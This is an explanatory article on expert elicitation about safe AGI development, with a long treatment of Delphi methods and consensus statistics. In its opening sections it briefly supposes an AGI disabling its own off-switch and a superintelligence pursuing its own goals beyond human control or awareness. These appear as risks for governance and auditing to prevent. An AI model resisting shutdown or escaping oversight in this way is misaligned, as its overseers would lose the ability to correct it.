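# Expert Elicitation on the Conditions for Safe Development of Advanced AI

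## What does it mean to ask experts for the conditions of safe AI development?

Expert elicitation uses a set procedure to collect judgements from selected experts on questions that the available data cannot settle. Since 2022, several groups have applied it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They have asked computer scientists, company staff, lawyers, diplomats and others what should be in place before and while developers build very capable AI systems. Some groups used anonymous questionnaires that experts could return to, some ran a single survey, and some had experts draft a text together.

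Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability. Neither term has a settled definition. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines AGI in nearly these words and acknowledges that the definition is vague. It also notes that the charter of OpenAI, one of the companies trying to build AGI, instead defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

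The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, uses stricter definitions in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), the first report of a long study. An AGI must also be able to edit its own code and act autonomously, so a system that equalled people at every cognitive task but could not edit its own code would be AGI for Schuett and colleagues but not for the Millennium Project. The report defines an ASI as an AGI that has become independent of people and pursues its own purposes. This definition matters more because it excludes any superintelligence under human control. An expert who thinks such control is possible has to dispute the definition before answering the question.

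An initial condition is a property of an AI system, its developer or its legal setting that should be in place before anyone builds or releases AGI.

The usual way to learn what makes a technology safe is to study how it has failed. This is possible for some harms from AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study with 272 experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud already hurt people daily. For many other risks, they write, data are limited and the field is changing fast, so they turned to expert judgement. Superintelligence is the extreme case because it has no accident record, and waiting for one may be unwise. Yudong Yang of Alibaba's research institute argues in the Millennium Project's first report that regulation has tended to follow a disaster, but after a disaster with AGI, the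 AGI may already be in control.

Experts infer their answers from present systems, theory and experience with other technologies. These inferences do not replace the missing data, and agreement among experts does not make them sound. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, says in the same report that developers should run many small experiments on a system while they still control it, and that the question should not be left to philosophers' speculation. His warning is fair, but someone still has to decide, before the system exists, which experiments a developer must run and what result should stop the work.

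### Glenn's argument from initial conditions

In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a 2023 paper for the European Commission, Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, argues explicitly for acting before superintelligence exists. Glenn assumes that superintelligence (ASI) will most likely grow out of AGI, and sets aside the possibility, acknowledged in a footnote, that it might develop alongside AGI or on its own. Glenn defines superintelligence as choosing its own goals and strategies without human awareness or understanding, so once it exists, people can no longer count on correcting it. Nobody knows how long the passage from AGI to ASI would take. It might be almost immediate, take years, or never happen. Glenn concludes that governing the initial conditions of AGI seems to be the only way to influence how a superintelligence treats humanity.

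He also argues that a treaty on AGI and a body to enforce it could take ten, twenty or more years to set up. Some experts in 2023 thought AGI was possible within ten to twenty years. If both estimates are right, governments that start only once AGI exists will be a decade or more late.

Listing conditions is only the first step, because Glenn wants each one to be precise enough for a third party to audit. He wants audit firms to work on the list with software experts. Two of his examples are that an AGI should be unable to turn off its own off-switch, and that its developer should keep detailed records of design and development for a future governance system to consult. An auditor can check the records by reading them, and can test the switch by giving the system every chance to disable it. But the test result holds only for the version tested, and an AGI in Glenn's sense keeps rewriting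 its code. He therefore asks for continuous auditing, unlike the annual audit of a company's accounts.

Glenn has made both stronger and weaker claims about how much initial conditions matter. In the summary of the 2023 paper, they "will determine" whether superintelligence benefits humanity, but later in the paper they "determine or at least influence" it. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), the report on the second phase of the study, claims only that good management of the transition to AGI is "likely to shape" the transition to ASI. Glenn (2026) keeps to the weaker wording in *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance*. He compares today's narrow AI to a child, AGI to a teenager and ASI to an adult whom the parents no longer control. The comparison fits only the weaker claim, because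 upbringing influences adults without determining them.

Even the weaker claim is argued by elimination. Glenn rules out every other way to influence a superintelligence, but it does not follow that initial conditions could influence one. The governance system would have to keep up with AGI, bind the whole world and be in place before AGI exists. He thinks each of these looks unfeasible and all of them together look impossible, but he would still try, because the alternative is to leave the outcome to chance.

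The Millennium Project's first report contains two brief remarks that count against the argument, though neither is a fully developed reply to Glenn. The project gathered its material from interviews, written answers and the experts' online statements.

Vint Cerf, a vice-president of Google and one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, thought that rules or guardrails might be clearer than initial conditions. In physics, an initial condition is the state from which a process starts, not an instruction. A rule is addressed to someone who should follow it, and a guardrail constrains a system while it runs. The project's wording has moved in Cerf's direction, whether or not because of him. The questions listed in the report's appendix mention only "initial conditions", but the heading above the answers has "initial conditions, rules, guardrails", and a later book by Glenn adds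 "regulations". Rules can be unclear too. Cerf offers Google's AI principles as a starting point, and one of them is to "be socially beneficial", which no auditor could test as it stands.

Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the Wolfram Language, says that initial conditions are not enough for a model to predict with certainty. Elsewhere in the report he appeals to computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose outcome can only be learned by running them. If AGI is a process of this kind, an auditor could know everything about its starting state and still be unable to certify what it will become. Wolfram also expects several countries to develop AGI and the resulting systems to hold one another in balance. In that case the outcome would depend on how the systems interact, and the starting state of any single one would matter less.

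If Cerf is right, Glenn has to change a label and rewrite each condition as a rule that names who must obey it and how an auditor would detect a breach, which is close to what Glenn asked for anyway. If Wolfram is also right, Glenn has to drop the word "determine" and give up any hope of a certificate, issued once, that a given AGI will lead to a benign superintelligence. Glenn's two examples, an off-switch and design records, are largely unaffected by Wolfram's point. An off-switch is useful precisely when a system does something that nobody predicted, and design records help people find out why. Unpredictability also strengthens the case for continuous audit. In the same report, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggests a more radical response. If developers cannot prove that a system will stay safe as it evolves, he would restrict them to kinds of AI for which such proofs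 are possible.

The remaining claim is that some properties, if in place early, make a bad outcome less likely or easier to stop. This is plausible for an off-switch. Neither Glenn's paper nor the objections to it give a figure for how much these properties change the odds.

### Forecasts, judgements of effectiveness and judgements of value

The Millennium Project in effect asked its experts which initial conditions would prevent a superintelligence that is not to humanity's liking. To answer, an expert has to predict whether and how superintelligence will emerge, judge which measures would change its course, and take a view on what humanity ought to like. Studies in this field often mix these tasks, although the answers need different kinds of support.

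A forecast is about what will happen. For example, Saeri and colleagues asked their panel how likely each of 24 risks was to cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, between late 2025 and late 2030. The panel's average estimate was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, assuming that organisations and governments add no further AI-specific safeguards.

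At the end of 2030, anyone can compare the 21.5% forecast with what happened. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 21.5% scores about 0.05 if no catastrophe occurs and about 0.62 if one does, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. One result is weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy, because an event with a true probability of 21.5% will happen about one time in five. A set of 24 forecasts is more informative, although the risks overlap, so one disaster could count under several of them.

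The forecast will be hard to score cleanly because some of the thresholds, such as global democratic collapse, are qualitative, and people will disagree about whether the world has crossed them. If governments do add safeguards before 2030, the forecast's assumption fails, and comparing it with what happened will be much less informative. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. These problems make the forecast harder to measure against events, but it is still about something that will or will not occur.

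A judgement about how well a measure would work can't be scored just by observing what happens. In its second phase, the Millennium Project asked how effective it would be to put all the most powerful AI chips into a limited number of computing centres under international supervision, with a treaty giving every member country equal access. Forty-two percent of participants rated the effectiveness high or very high. If no government builds such centres, their effect can't be observed. If governments do build them and the next decade passes without a disaster, the centres may have prevented one, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. Scoring the ratings would require knowing what would have happened without the centres, with everything else the same.

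Researchers can bring a question about a measure's effectiveness closer to a forecast by asking for the probability of harm with and without the measure. Saeri and colleagues did something like this when they asked about a second scenario, in which organisations and governments adopt pragmatic mitigations. The difference between the two answers is the panel's estimate of the mitigations' effect. At most one of the scenarios will happen, so researchers can't check that difference against events, though they may be able to check one of the answers. Evidence from comparable measures in other fields can make a judgement of effectiveness more or less credible, but it is a weaker test than scoring a forecast against the outcome.

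A judgement of value concerns what ought to be done. Schuett and colleagues asked respondents whether AGI labs should assess the risks of a model before deploying it, and 98% somewhat or strongly agreed. No event could show them to be wrong. If a company skips the assessment and nothing bad happens, it may have been lucky, and it still should have done the assessment. Most respondents presumably believed that assessments catch dangers, that the cost is acceptable and that companies owe this much to the public. Somebody who disagreed might have rejected any one of those beliefs, and the answer scale does not show which.

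Knowing how engineers train AI models gives a person some advantage in judging what a test will catch, but no obvious advantage in deciding how much risk the public should bear. The Millennium Project seems to have seen this difficulty when choosing its panel, since for its second phase it went beyond AGI specialists to include politicians, international lawyers, diplomats and ethicists. A wider panel represents more interests and more kinds of knowledge, but its conclusions about acceptable risk are still value judgements rather than findings.

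A single term can combine several questions. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility for a risk by who can address it, who should address it, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. A government might have a duty to address a risk that only a company, which has no such duty, can address. An expert who gives one rating for responsibility has to weigh these criteria privately.

### Conditions on the system, the developer and the international setting

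Conditions also differ in what they apply to. The protected off-switch is a condition on the AI system. The design records are a condition on the developer, and so is the risk assessment in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, whose statements all concern what AGI labs should do. Glenn's demand for globally enforceable governance is a condition on the international setting, and no company can meet it.

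The object of a condition is easily confused with the party that has to act on it. The Millennium Project's second report has separate lists of requirements for developers, governments, the United Nations and users, and it puts the off-switch requirement in the list for developers. That is sensible, since developers have to build the switch. But the condition is about the machine, so an auditor checking whether it holds must examine the machine and not rely on a company's promise to build a switch.

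Glenn's argument needs conditions at all three levels. Even if one developer and its system met every condition, a competitor in another country might meet none, and a superintelligence could then emerge from the competitor's AGI. He therefore insists on global enforcement as well as national licences. His deadline has shifted, however. In 2023 he wanted the governance system established before AGI exists, but in January 2026 he wrote that national licensing and a UN agency must be in place before AGI is released on the internet. The later wording would allow a company to run an AGI internally before these are in place, and by his own account of how quickly such a system might change, governance could then come too late.

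In the Millennium Project's first report, an anonymous former OECD specialist in existential risk answered the question about initial conditions by listing capacities humanity needs, and mentioned no properties of the machines themselves. Before AGI emerges, the expert wrote, humanity needs to be able to anticipate what AI systems may become, assess their benefits and risks, make legitimate decisions about whether and when to allow them, and enforce those decisions on everyone concerned. The expert believed humanity did not yet have enough capacity for any of these.

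## How does a Delphi study work, and what are the alternatives?

In the early 1950s, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the United States Air Force, wanted to know how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. RAND had no record of such an attack to study. It could have collected extensive data and built a computer model, but Linstone and Turoff (1975) point out in *The Delphi Method* that a model of that size was almost beyond the computers of the time, and that guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy would still have dominated its results.

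Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner, pick the best industrial targets and estimate how many 20-kiloton bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by three-quarters. The experts were four economists, a specialist in the physical vulnerability of targets, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to Mukherjee (2017), in *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, they received production figures and the locations of targets, and answered anonymously in five rounds, a week apart. Their first estimates ran from 50 bombs to 5,000, with a median (the middle answer) of 200. By the fifth round the range was 167 to 360 and the median was 276.

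The highest estimate was a hundred times the lowest at the start and little more than twice the lowest at the end. The median also rose by more than a third, so the experts did more than move toward the middle of their first answers. We can't check whether 276 was a good estimate because the attack never happened. Mukherjee notes that the experts may have agreed on a wrong number, and that they could have talked to one another between rounds, which would have broken their anonymity.

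RAND's 1951 report stayed secret for ten years, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The Air Force, which flew long-range bombers, welcomed the report, and the Navy rejected it. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), the public account of the experiment, describes the method's aim as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. The experiment could not show that the consensus was reliable. The estimates converged, but with a single panel and no comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the movement came from feedback and how much from thinking about the same question five times.

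### Anonymity, repetition and controlled feedback

Delphi grew out of dissatisfaction with meetings. Gordon (2016) writes in *The Delphi Method* that in a conference room the loudest voice may win over the soundest argument, and people hesitate to abandon an opinion in front of colleagues who have heard them state it. Anonymity addresses both problems, since a junior expert can contradict a famous one, who can then change position without the others knowing.

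Delphi studies differ in how much anonymity they give panel members. In the strict form that Gordon describes, no panel member knows who else is taking part. Many researchers now promise only that no answer will carry a name. *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), the Millennium Project's invitation to the second phase of its study, says that the organisers will not attribute answers but will list respondents in the report unless they object. This weaker form lets readers see who was on the panel, but in a small field, colleagues may recognise whose argument they are reading.

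Repeating the ratings gives experts a chance to correct themselves. Saeri and colleagues explain that some first-round disagreement is artificial, because experts have understood a definition differently or have not thought the matter through. A second rating can remove that disagreement while leaving genuine differences of opinion.

With controlled feedback, the researchers decide what passes between panel members. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, saw this as protection against noise, the talk in a meeting that has little to do with the problem. He also wanted a statistic, such as the median, to stand as the group's answer. Researchers can calculate a median while experts still disagree, so the last dissenters face less pressure than they would on a committee that must sign a common text. Some pressure remains, since an expert who learns that nearly everyone else chose a different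 number may change their answer without having heard a good argument.

Linstone and Turoff concede that a written exchange like Delphi loses tone of voice, gestures and looks, which can be informative. They list the belief that Delphi can replace all other forms of communication among the common reasons Delphi studies fail.

### The steps of a classical Delphi

Gordon says the question in a Delphi study should be sharp and answerable. RAND fixed the size of the bombs and the cut in output, so the seven numbers were comparable. A more open question brings in ideas that the researchers have not had, but the answers are harder to compare. Linstone and Turoff warn that researchers who specify too much can impose their own view of a problem on the panel. Gordon recommends a trial in which about ten people help word the questions and then fill in the questionnaire, so that the researchers find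 out what people misread.

A trial does not reveal every flaw in a questionnaire. In Gordon's own model question, panel members rate ways of preventing nuclear proliferation from 1, the least "effective and practical", to 10, the most. They cannot properly rate a treaty that would work perfectly but that no government would sign, because it is effective but not practical. Two separate scales would solve the problem but would make the questionnaire longer.

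The researchers then choose panel members for what they know, as a purposive sample. The panel's answers cannot be used to estimate what the whole field thinks or, Gordon adds, to predict what another Delphi panel would answer. Searching the literature for candidates misses experts who have not published, and asking experts to name others can turn up a clique. Gordon suggests listing candidates in a table against the skills the study needs, so that the researchers can see gaps before sending invitations. He also thinks that forecasts, judgements of what is desirable and judgements of policy may each need different experts, which is awkward for a study that asks one panel for all three.

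Rowe and Wright (2001) advise using five to 20 experts, while Gordon reports that most studies use 15 to 35. Researchers can read every comment from a small panel closely, but losing one member may leave a whole subject uncovered. A large panel covers more subjects, but its members' reasons are harder to summarise. On Gordon's figures, 35 to 75 percent of the people invited will accept and 40 to 75 percent of participants will respond, so 80 invitations could yield between 11 and 45 answers.

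Next the study needs items to rate. In a classical Delphi, the panel proposes them in an open first round. For RAND's first widely read Delphi forecast, published by Gordon and Helmer in 1964, panel members proposed future developments in fields such as automation and space travel, then estimated the year by which each had a 50 percent chance of occurring. Researchers can also write the list themselves or borrow one, as Saeri and colleagues did with an existing classification of 24 risks. This saves a round and makes results easier to compare with other work, but the panel can rate only what is on the list. Gordon's compromise is a prepared list that the panel can add to, though late additions go through fewer rounds of rating and criticism.

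Gordon illustrates the rating rounds with the question of when people will first land on Mars. Each member gives a date, and the researchers then decide whom to ask for reasons. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) asks only those whose answers lie outside the interquartile range, the middle half of all answers, to defend or reconsider them. This means less work for most of the panel and collects the arguments most likely to change minds. But it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, and an expert who is tired of writing justifications can avoid them by moving towards the middle. If everyone gives reasons, as in the study by Saeri and colleagues, the work is equal, and researchers can also see when two experts have chosen the same rating for incompatible reasons.

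The feedback consists of numbers and arguments. The choice between reporting a mean and a median can matter a great deal. In RAND's first round, a single estimate of 5,000 raised the mean above 800, while the median was 200. Experts told the mean might well have revised their estimates in a different direction from experts told the median.

To share the panelists' arguments, the researchers can give the panel every comment or write a summary. Gordon prefers a summary because it gives each argument the same weight, however eloquent its author. But summarizing gives the researchers a good deal of power, and the panel can't easily correct a summary of comments it hasn't seen.

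In the Mars example, a panel member who expects a late landing might write that robots can do everything people could do there. In the next questionnaire, researchers send this argument to the whole panel, along with the new group estimate, and invite members to refute it. One of them might reply that only people could build a habitat for later settlers. In the fourth and last questionnaire, researchers present both arguments and ask for a final date. They can treat silence as an unchanged answer or ask every member to confirm or revise. Asking everyone takes more work, but without it, it is hard to tell whether silent members stand by their answers or just didn't reconsider them.

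A study also needs a rule for stopping. Mukherjee describes a moderator who repeats the exercise until satisfied that there is some sort of consensus, which is a poor rule because it lets researchers continue until they get the result they hoped for. A fixed number of rounds avoids this problem and lets experts know how much time they are giving. Another option is to stop when the answers hardly change between rounds, whether or not the panel agrees. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reports that in RAND's experiments the spread of answers usually shrank from round to round, mostly between the first and second, so a fifth round may add little. With questionnaires on paper or by e-mail, each round takes weeks, and some members leave. If most of those who leave are dissenters, the spread narrows even though nobody has changed their mind. Linstone and Turoff call the result an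 artificial consensus and blame researchers who leave disagreements unexplored.

The final report usually gives the average of the last round's answers as the group's judgement. It can also report how much the answers still differ and why. Gordon considers the arguments for the extreme positions a useful product in themselves, and they may be more useful to a decision-maker than the average.

### The policy Delphi

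Murray Turoff devised the policy Delphi around 1970 for questions on which informed people disagree about what to do. Its organisers recruit people who will argue for the different sides, and they look for the strongest opposing positions instead of trying to bring the panel to agreement. The decision-maker then chooses from a set of options, with the best case for and against each.

Members of a policy Delphi panel propose options and rate them on separate scales, such as desirability and feasibility. Separate scales help to show what the members disagree about. For example, two experts might both give a low rating to the Millennium Project's proposal to put the most powerful AI chips into internationally supervised centres, one because a state could build a secret centre and the other because the great powers would never sign the treaty. The median rating would not show these different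 reasons. The organisers would show each expert the other's reason, ask supporters of the proposal to reply, and then have everyone rate it again.

Participants have less reason to give way to the majority when the study is not designed to find one. But the results are easy to misuse. An argument held by two people can take up as much of the report as one held by twenty, and advocates may exaggerate their ratings to help their side. Organisers who invite no one from a particular camp will probably not hear its best argument.

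### The Real-Time Delphi

Linstone and Turoff used the term "real-time Delphi" in 1975 for a conference in which a computer compiled the group's answers. The web-based version that the Millennium Project uses comes from Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease, who described it in 2006. A participant opens an online questionnaire and submits ratings and reasons. The software immediately updates the group average and shows it with other participants' reasons. When participants come back, whether a minute or a week later, they see their old answers beside the current average and can change them. The study runs continuously until a closing date instead of in separate rounds.

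This removes the weeks of waiting and makes a worldwide panel much easier to run. Participants can also read each other's reasons in their original words, so they rely less on a research team's summary. In the Millennium Project's 2023 study, participants could return as often as they liked until the end of December and answer only the questions they felt comfortable with. Letting them skip questions is sensible when a questionnaire covers topics from the technical properties of AGI to the structure of a United Nations agency, but each question may then have a different panel, which makes it harder to compare results between questions.

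Without rounds, participants no longer all see the same feedback at the same time. The first participant has nothing to react to, while the last sees an almost finished result. An early cluster of answers could pull later ones towards it. People who answered early will miss a good argument posted on the last day unless they return, which they don't have to do. Somebody who fills in the form once and leaves has in effect answered a one-time survey, possibly after looking at other people's answers.

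The organisers also have less chance to fix the questionnaire. In a classical Delphi, they can reword an item between rounds if half the panel has misread it. In a computer-run exercise, as Linstone and Turoff observed, organisers have to settle the form of the exchange before it starts. If they rewrite a question halfway through, some of the answers will be to the old wording and some to the new.

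### One-time surveys, IDEA and SHELF

A one-time survey, such as the one by Schuett and colleagues on the practices of AGI labs, gives respondents no feedback, so their answers are independent of one another, unlike those in the last round of a Delphi. This independence is an advantage for finding out what a profession currently believes. A survey is also quicker and cheaper, and with a random sample and a good response rate, it can support conclusions about people who did not take part. Its weakness is that respondents who misunderstand an item cannot revise their answers, and researchers may never notice the misunderstanding.

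Interviews can fall between the two. Gordon describes a technique called feed-forward, in which the interviewer tells each expert what earlier ones have said. Experts interviewed early and late therefore answer with different information, much as they do in a Real-Time Delphi.

A survey or Delphi study that collects only a single number from each expert does not record how sure each expert is. RAND's final range of 167 to 360 bombs shows how much seven experts' answers differed. All seven could have answered 276 even if each thought that half or twice as many bombs might be enough. Protocols for eliciting probabilities record each expert's uncertainty. Delphi researchers can do this too, as Saeri and colleagues did when they had their panel spread probabilities over five levels of harm.

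IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Suppose the question is how likely a particular safeguard is to fail within a year. Each expert privately states the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and a best estimate, say 5, 40 and 15 percent. Considering the extremes first makes it harder to fix on a first guess and neglect other possibilities. The facilitator shows all the estimates without names, and the experts discuss them to find out where they have read the question differently or know different facts. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these without requiring the experts to agree.

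The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. The experts usually meet in a workshop. Each privately gives a few values that describe a probability distribution, such as the median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's values and displays the curves for discussion. The group then has to agree on the distribution that a rational and impartial observer would hold after listening to them. Experts can accept this distribution without giving up their private opinions. But open discussion lets outspoken experts dominate, which Delphi tries to prevent, so a lot depends on the facilitator.

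Both protocols need a question precise enough to have a true answer, so they do not suit judgements of value.

| Method | Feedback | Anonymity | Cost | Suitable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Delphi | Summary of ratings and reasons after each round | Answers carry no names | Weeks per round, much staff work | Forecasts and ratings that benefit from an exchange of reasons |
| Policy Delphi | Opposing arguments and replies to them | Answers carry no names | As for a classical Delphi, with more text to analyse | Disputed policy choices |
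| Real-Time Delphi | Current average and reasons, at any time | Answers carry no names unless participants sign them | Software and recruitment, little work between answers | Many items, large and scattered panels |
| One-time survey | None | Usual, but not essential | Low | What a field thinks now |
| IDEA | Other experts' estimates, then discussion | Estimates carry no names, discussion is usually open | Facilitator and several hours per expert | Probabilities and quantities, without forced agreement |
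| SHELF | Other experts' distributions, then discussion | Private first estimates, then an open workshop | High for each quantity | A few important quantities that need one agreed distribution |

### What researchers should report

Researchers can run a Delphi study in so many ways that readers learn little from the word "Delphi" in a title. Two reporting checklists from 2024 are meant to help. ACCORD, the Accurate Consensus Reporting Document, covers Delphi studies and other consensus methods in biomedicine, and DELPHISTAR covers Delphi studies in the health and social sciences. Most of their items also apply unchanged to research on AI.

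Under these guidelines, authors explain how they selected and recruited the panel, where the items came from, how many rounds they ran and what feedback the members received. They state how they defined consensus and how many people answered in each round. ACCORD also covers funding, conflicts of interest and departures from the original plan.

Readers can use the number of answers in each round to check whether agreement grew while the panel shrank. The definition of consensus is informative only if the researchers chose it before seeing the ratings, since afterwards they can pick a threshold that suits the result. The checklists cover only how a study is reported, so a bad study can still comply. For example, researchers who recruited only their friends could comply by disclosing this, though readers would then at least know about it.

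A Real-Time Delphi fits these requirements badly because it has no rounds to report on. Its organisers could instead report how many participants came back, how many changed an answer, and how each item's average moved before the closing date. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether participants reconsidered anything or only filled in a survey that displayed its running results.

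## When does a panel count as agreeing?

Suppose twelve experts rate two proposed safety measures on a scale from 1 to 10. Measure A gets six 10s, one 9, one 3, two 2s and two 1s. Measure B gets ten 8s and two 9s. Whether the panel prefers A or B depends on how the researchers summarise the ratings.

The mean is the ordinary average. With twelve ratings ranked in order, the median is halfway between the sixth and the seventh. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the ratings. Researchers can also choose a cut-off and report the share of the panel whose ratings reached it.

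| Summary | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings at 9 or 10 | 58% | 17% |
| Share of ratings at 8 or more | 58% | 100% |
| Median | 9.5 | 8 |
| Mean | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Interquartile range | 8 | 0 |
| Share of ratings at 3 or less | 42% | 0% |

A scores higher than B on the median and on the share of 9s and 10s, a measure the Millennium Project used in its AGI study, but lower on the mean. Lowering the cut-off from 9 to 8 raises B's share from 17% to 100% but doesn't change A's.

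A's high median is misleading, because five of the twelve experts rated A at 3 or lower. The mean is no better, because 6.5 is not close to any expert's rating. The interquartile range of 8 is the first sign that the panel has split into two groups.

The interquartile range can also mislead, because it leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the ratings. If the two experts who gave B a 9 changed their ratings to 1, B's interquartile range would still be 0 and its median would still be 8. Its mean would fall to 6.8, close to A's, even though ten experts would favor B and two would reject it, compared with a seven-to-five split on A.

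"Consensus" can also mean two different things. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a narrative review, distinguishes agreement with a statement from agreement among the experts. If all twelve experts gave an item a 1, they would agree perfectly with one another that the item is bad. Item A has majority support but little agreement among the experts. Item B has both majority support and agreement among the experts, though they are slightly less enthusiastic about it.

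### Thresholds in published studies

A consensus threshold is the rule for when a panel counts as agreeing. Most of the evidence on how researchers set it comes from medicine and public health, where Delphi studies are common. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 studies published between 2018 and 2021. In 81% of them, researchers defined consensus as a percentage of the panel giving the same or neighbouring ratings. The required percentage was usually 70, 75 or 80, with a median of 75 and a range from 40 to 100. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) also found a median of 75% in a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from the previous decade. The lowest threshold in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, a map of 12 earlier reviews, is 20%, which would let a panel count as agreeing even if 80% of its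 members disagreed.

The choice between a threshold of 70%, 75% or 80% often matters less than which points on the scale count as agreement, as item B shows. The median study in Schifano and Niederberger's review had 26 experts in its last round, so the three thresholds correspond to 19, 20 and 21 people. Schifano and Niederberger also describe an experiment in which Lange and colleagues compared scales of three, five and nine points with the same 75% threshold. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, but the researchers had counted different numbers of points as agreement on each scale. "75% agreement" therefore means little unless researchers also state the scale and the ratings they counted.

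Researchers who chose the rule after seeing item A's ratings could require only that half the panel rate an item 9 or 10, and A would pass. Of the 100 studies that Diamond and colleagues examined, 98 aimed to assess consensus, 72 defined it and 64 defined it in advance. Researchers concluded that their panel had reached consensus in 86 studies, but they had specified a threshold value beforehand in only 42 of those.

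More recent practice looks no better. In Schifano and Niederberger's sample, 36% of studies reported a rule fixed in advance, 3% reported one fixed afterwards, and 61% did not report when the rule was fixed. Some of that 61% may well have had a rule fixed in advance. But the reviewers excluded studies that did not define consensus, so the health literature as a whole is probably worse than these figures suggest. The map of earlier reviews includes a much higher figure of 89% for one sample of 100 studies, which matches 64 of the 72 studies that defined consensus. The map's other figures for rules fixed in advance lie between 43% and 47%.

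Even a threshold set honestly and early can conceal a minority. If nine of twelve experts rate an item 10 and three rate it 1, the item passes a 75% rule although a quarter of the panel thinks it worthless. A second condition can catch this. *A comprehensive mobility discharge assessment framework for older adults transitioning from hospital-to-home*, a study protocol, requires at least 70% of ratings to be 7 or more and no more than 15% to be 3 or less. The item with three 1s fails the second requirement, and item A fails both. Another option is to limit the spread of ratings, as *Co-design to consensus* did by requiring an interquartile range of at most 1 on a five-point scale in addition to more than 75% agreement.

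In their Delphi study of AI risks, Saeri and colleagues counted ratings of vulnerability and responsibility as consensus if at least 90% were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a majority were on the median. Without the second condition, a panel split evenly between 2, 3 and 4 would count as agreeing, because every rating would be within one point of 3. But the size of the required majority is unclear. It is more than 60% in the paper's methods section and more than 50% in its supplement, while the captions of the figures that mark consensus include only the 90% condition. An item with 55% of ratings on the median and the rest one point away would pass under the supplement's rule but fail under the methods section's. The discrepancy doesn't affect near-unanimous items, but a reader can't be sure what the consensus mark means for a borderline one.

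Measures of agreement also depend on features of a study unrelated to what the experts think. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, ran 1,000 simulations of a three-round Delphi with panels of six to 50 members. They scored how strongly each measure depended on the design of the study, from 0 for no dependence to 1 for full dependence. The interquartile range was the measure most dependent on panel size, scoring 0.396 against 0.130 for the next highest. Researchers should therefore be careful when comparing interquartile ranges from a panel of 10 and a panel of 50. Seven of the nine measures depended substantially on how readily the simulated experts conformed to the group, so when one of those seven shows high agreement, the experts may have been persuaded or may only have gone along with the others.

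### Stability between rounds

Stability is the extent to which answers stay the same from one round to the next. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* gives an example with three rounds. In the first, 42% of the panel strongly agreed with an item, 42% agreed, 8% had no opinion and 8% disagreed. In the second, 40% strongly agreed and 60% agreed, and in the third the panel was split evenly between the two. The median rating of the item's importance went from 3 to 2 and stayed there, while the standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings are from the mean, fell from 1.78 to 1.03 and then to 0.60.

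The ratings were still converging in the third round, although the median had settled by the second. The number of respondents also seems to have changed, because percentages of 42 and 8 fit a panel of twelve but 40 and 60 do not. Part of the movement between the first two rounds may therefore come from a change in who answered.

A panel's answers can be stable even when its members disagree. If the experts who rated item A gave the same ratings again after reading one another's reasons, their answers would be stable but as divided as before. Another round would probably waste their time, and the researchers would already have a solid finding that informed people disagree. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, only 9% of studies ended when answers were stable, while 23% ended when the panel reached consensus and 30% after a fixed number of rounds.

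Ending the rounds once the panel reaches consensus is risky if the consensus is partly a product of the feedback. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when they learned that over 75% of the panel shared it. An item that barely passes the threshold in one round could therefore pass comfortably in the next without anyone having offered a new argument. To keep the questionnaire short, researchers often drop an item once it has passed, so they can't find out whether the agreement would have lasted.

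### Pooling probabilities

For probabilities, researchers usually want a single figure from the panel and not a verdict on whether it agrees. The simplest way to get one is a linear pool, a weighted average of the experts' probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability given by expert i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights, each of the n experts counts for 1/n. Saeri and colleagues weighted their experts equally and got an average of 21.5% for the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities. Their 95% interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows roughly how much this average might have moved with a different draw of similar experts. Individual answers were much further apart, and Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe.

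An average can hide these differences, as item A's mean does. Ten experts who each say 10% have the same average as nine who say 1% and one who says 91%. In the second case, a decision-maker should find out what the tenth expert knows or has misunderstood before using the average.

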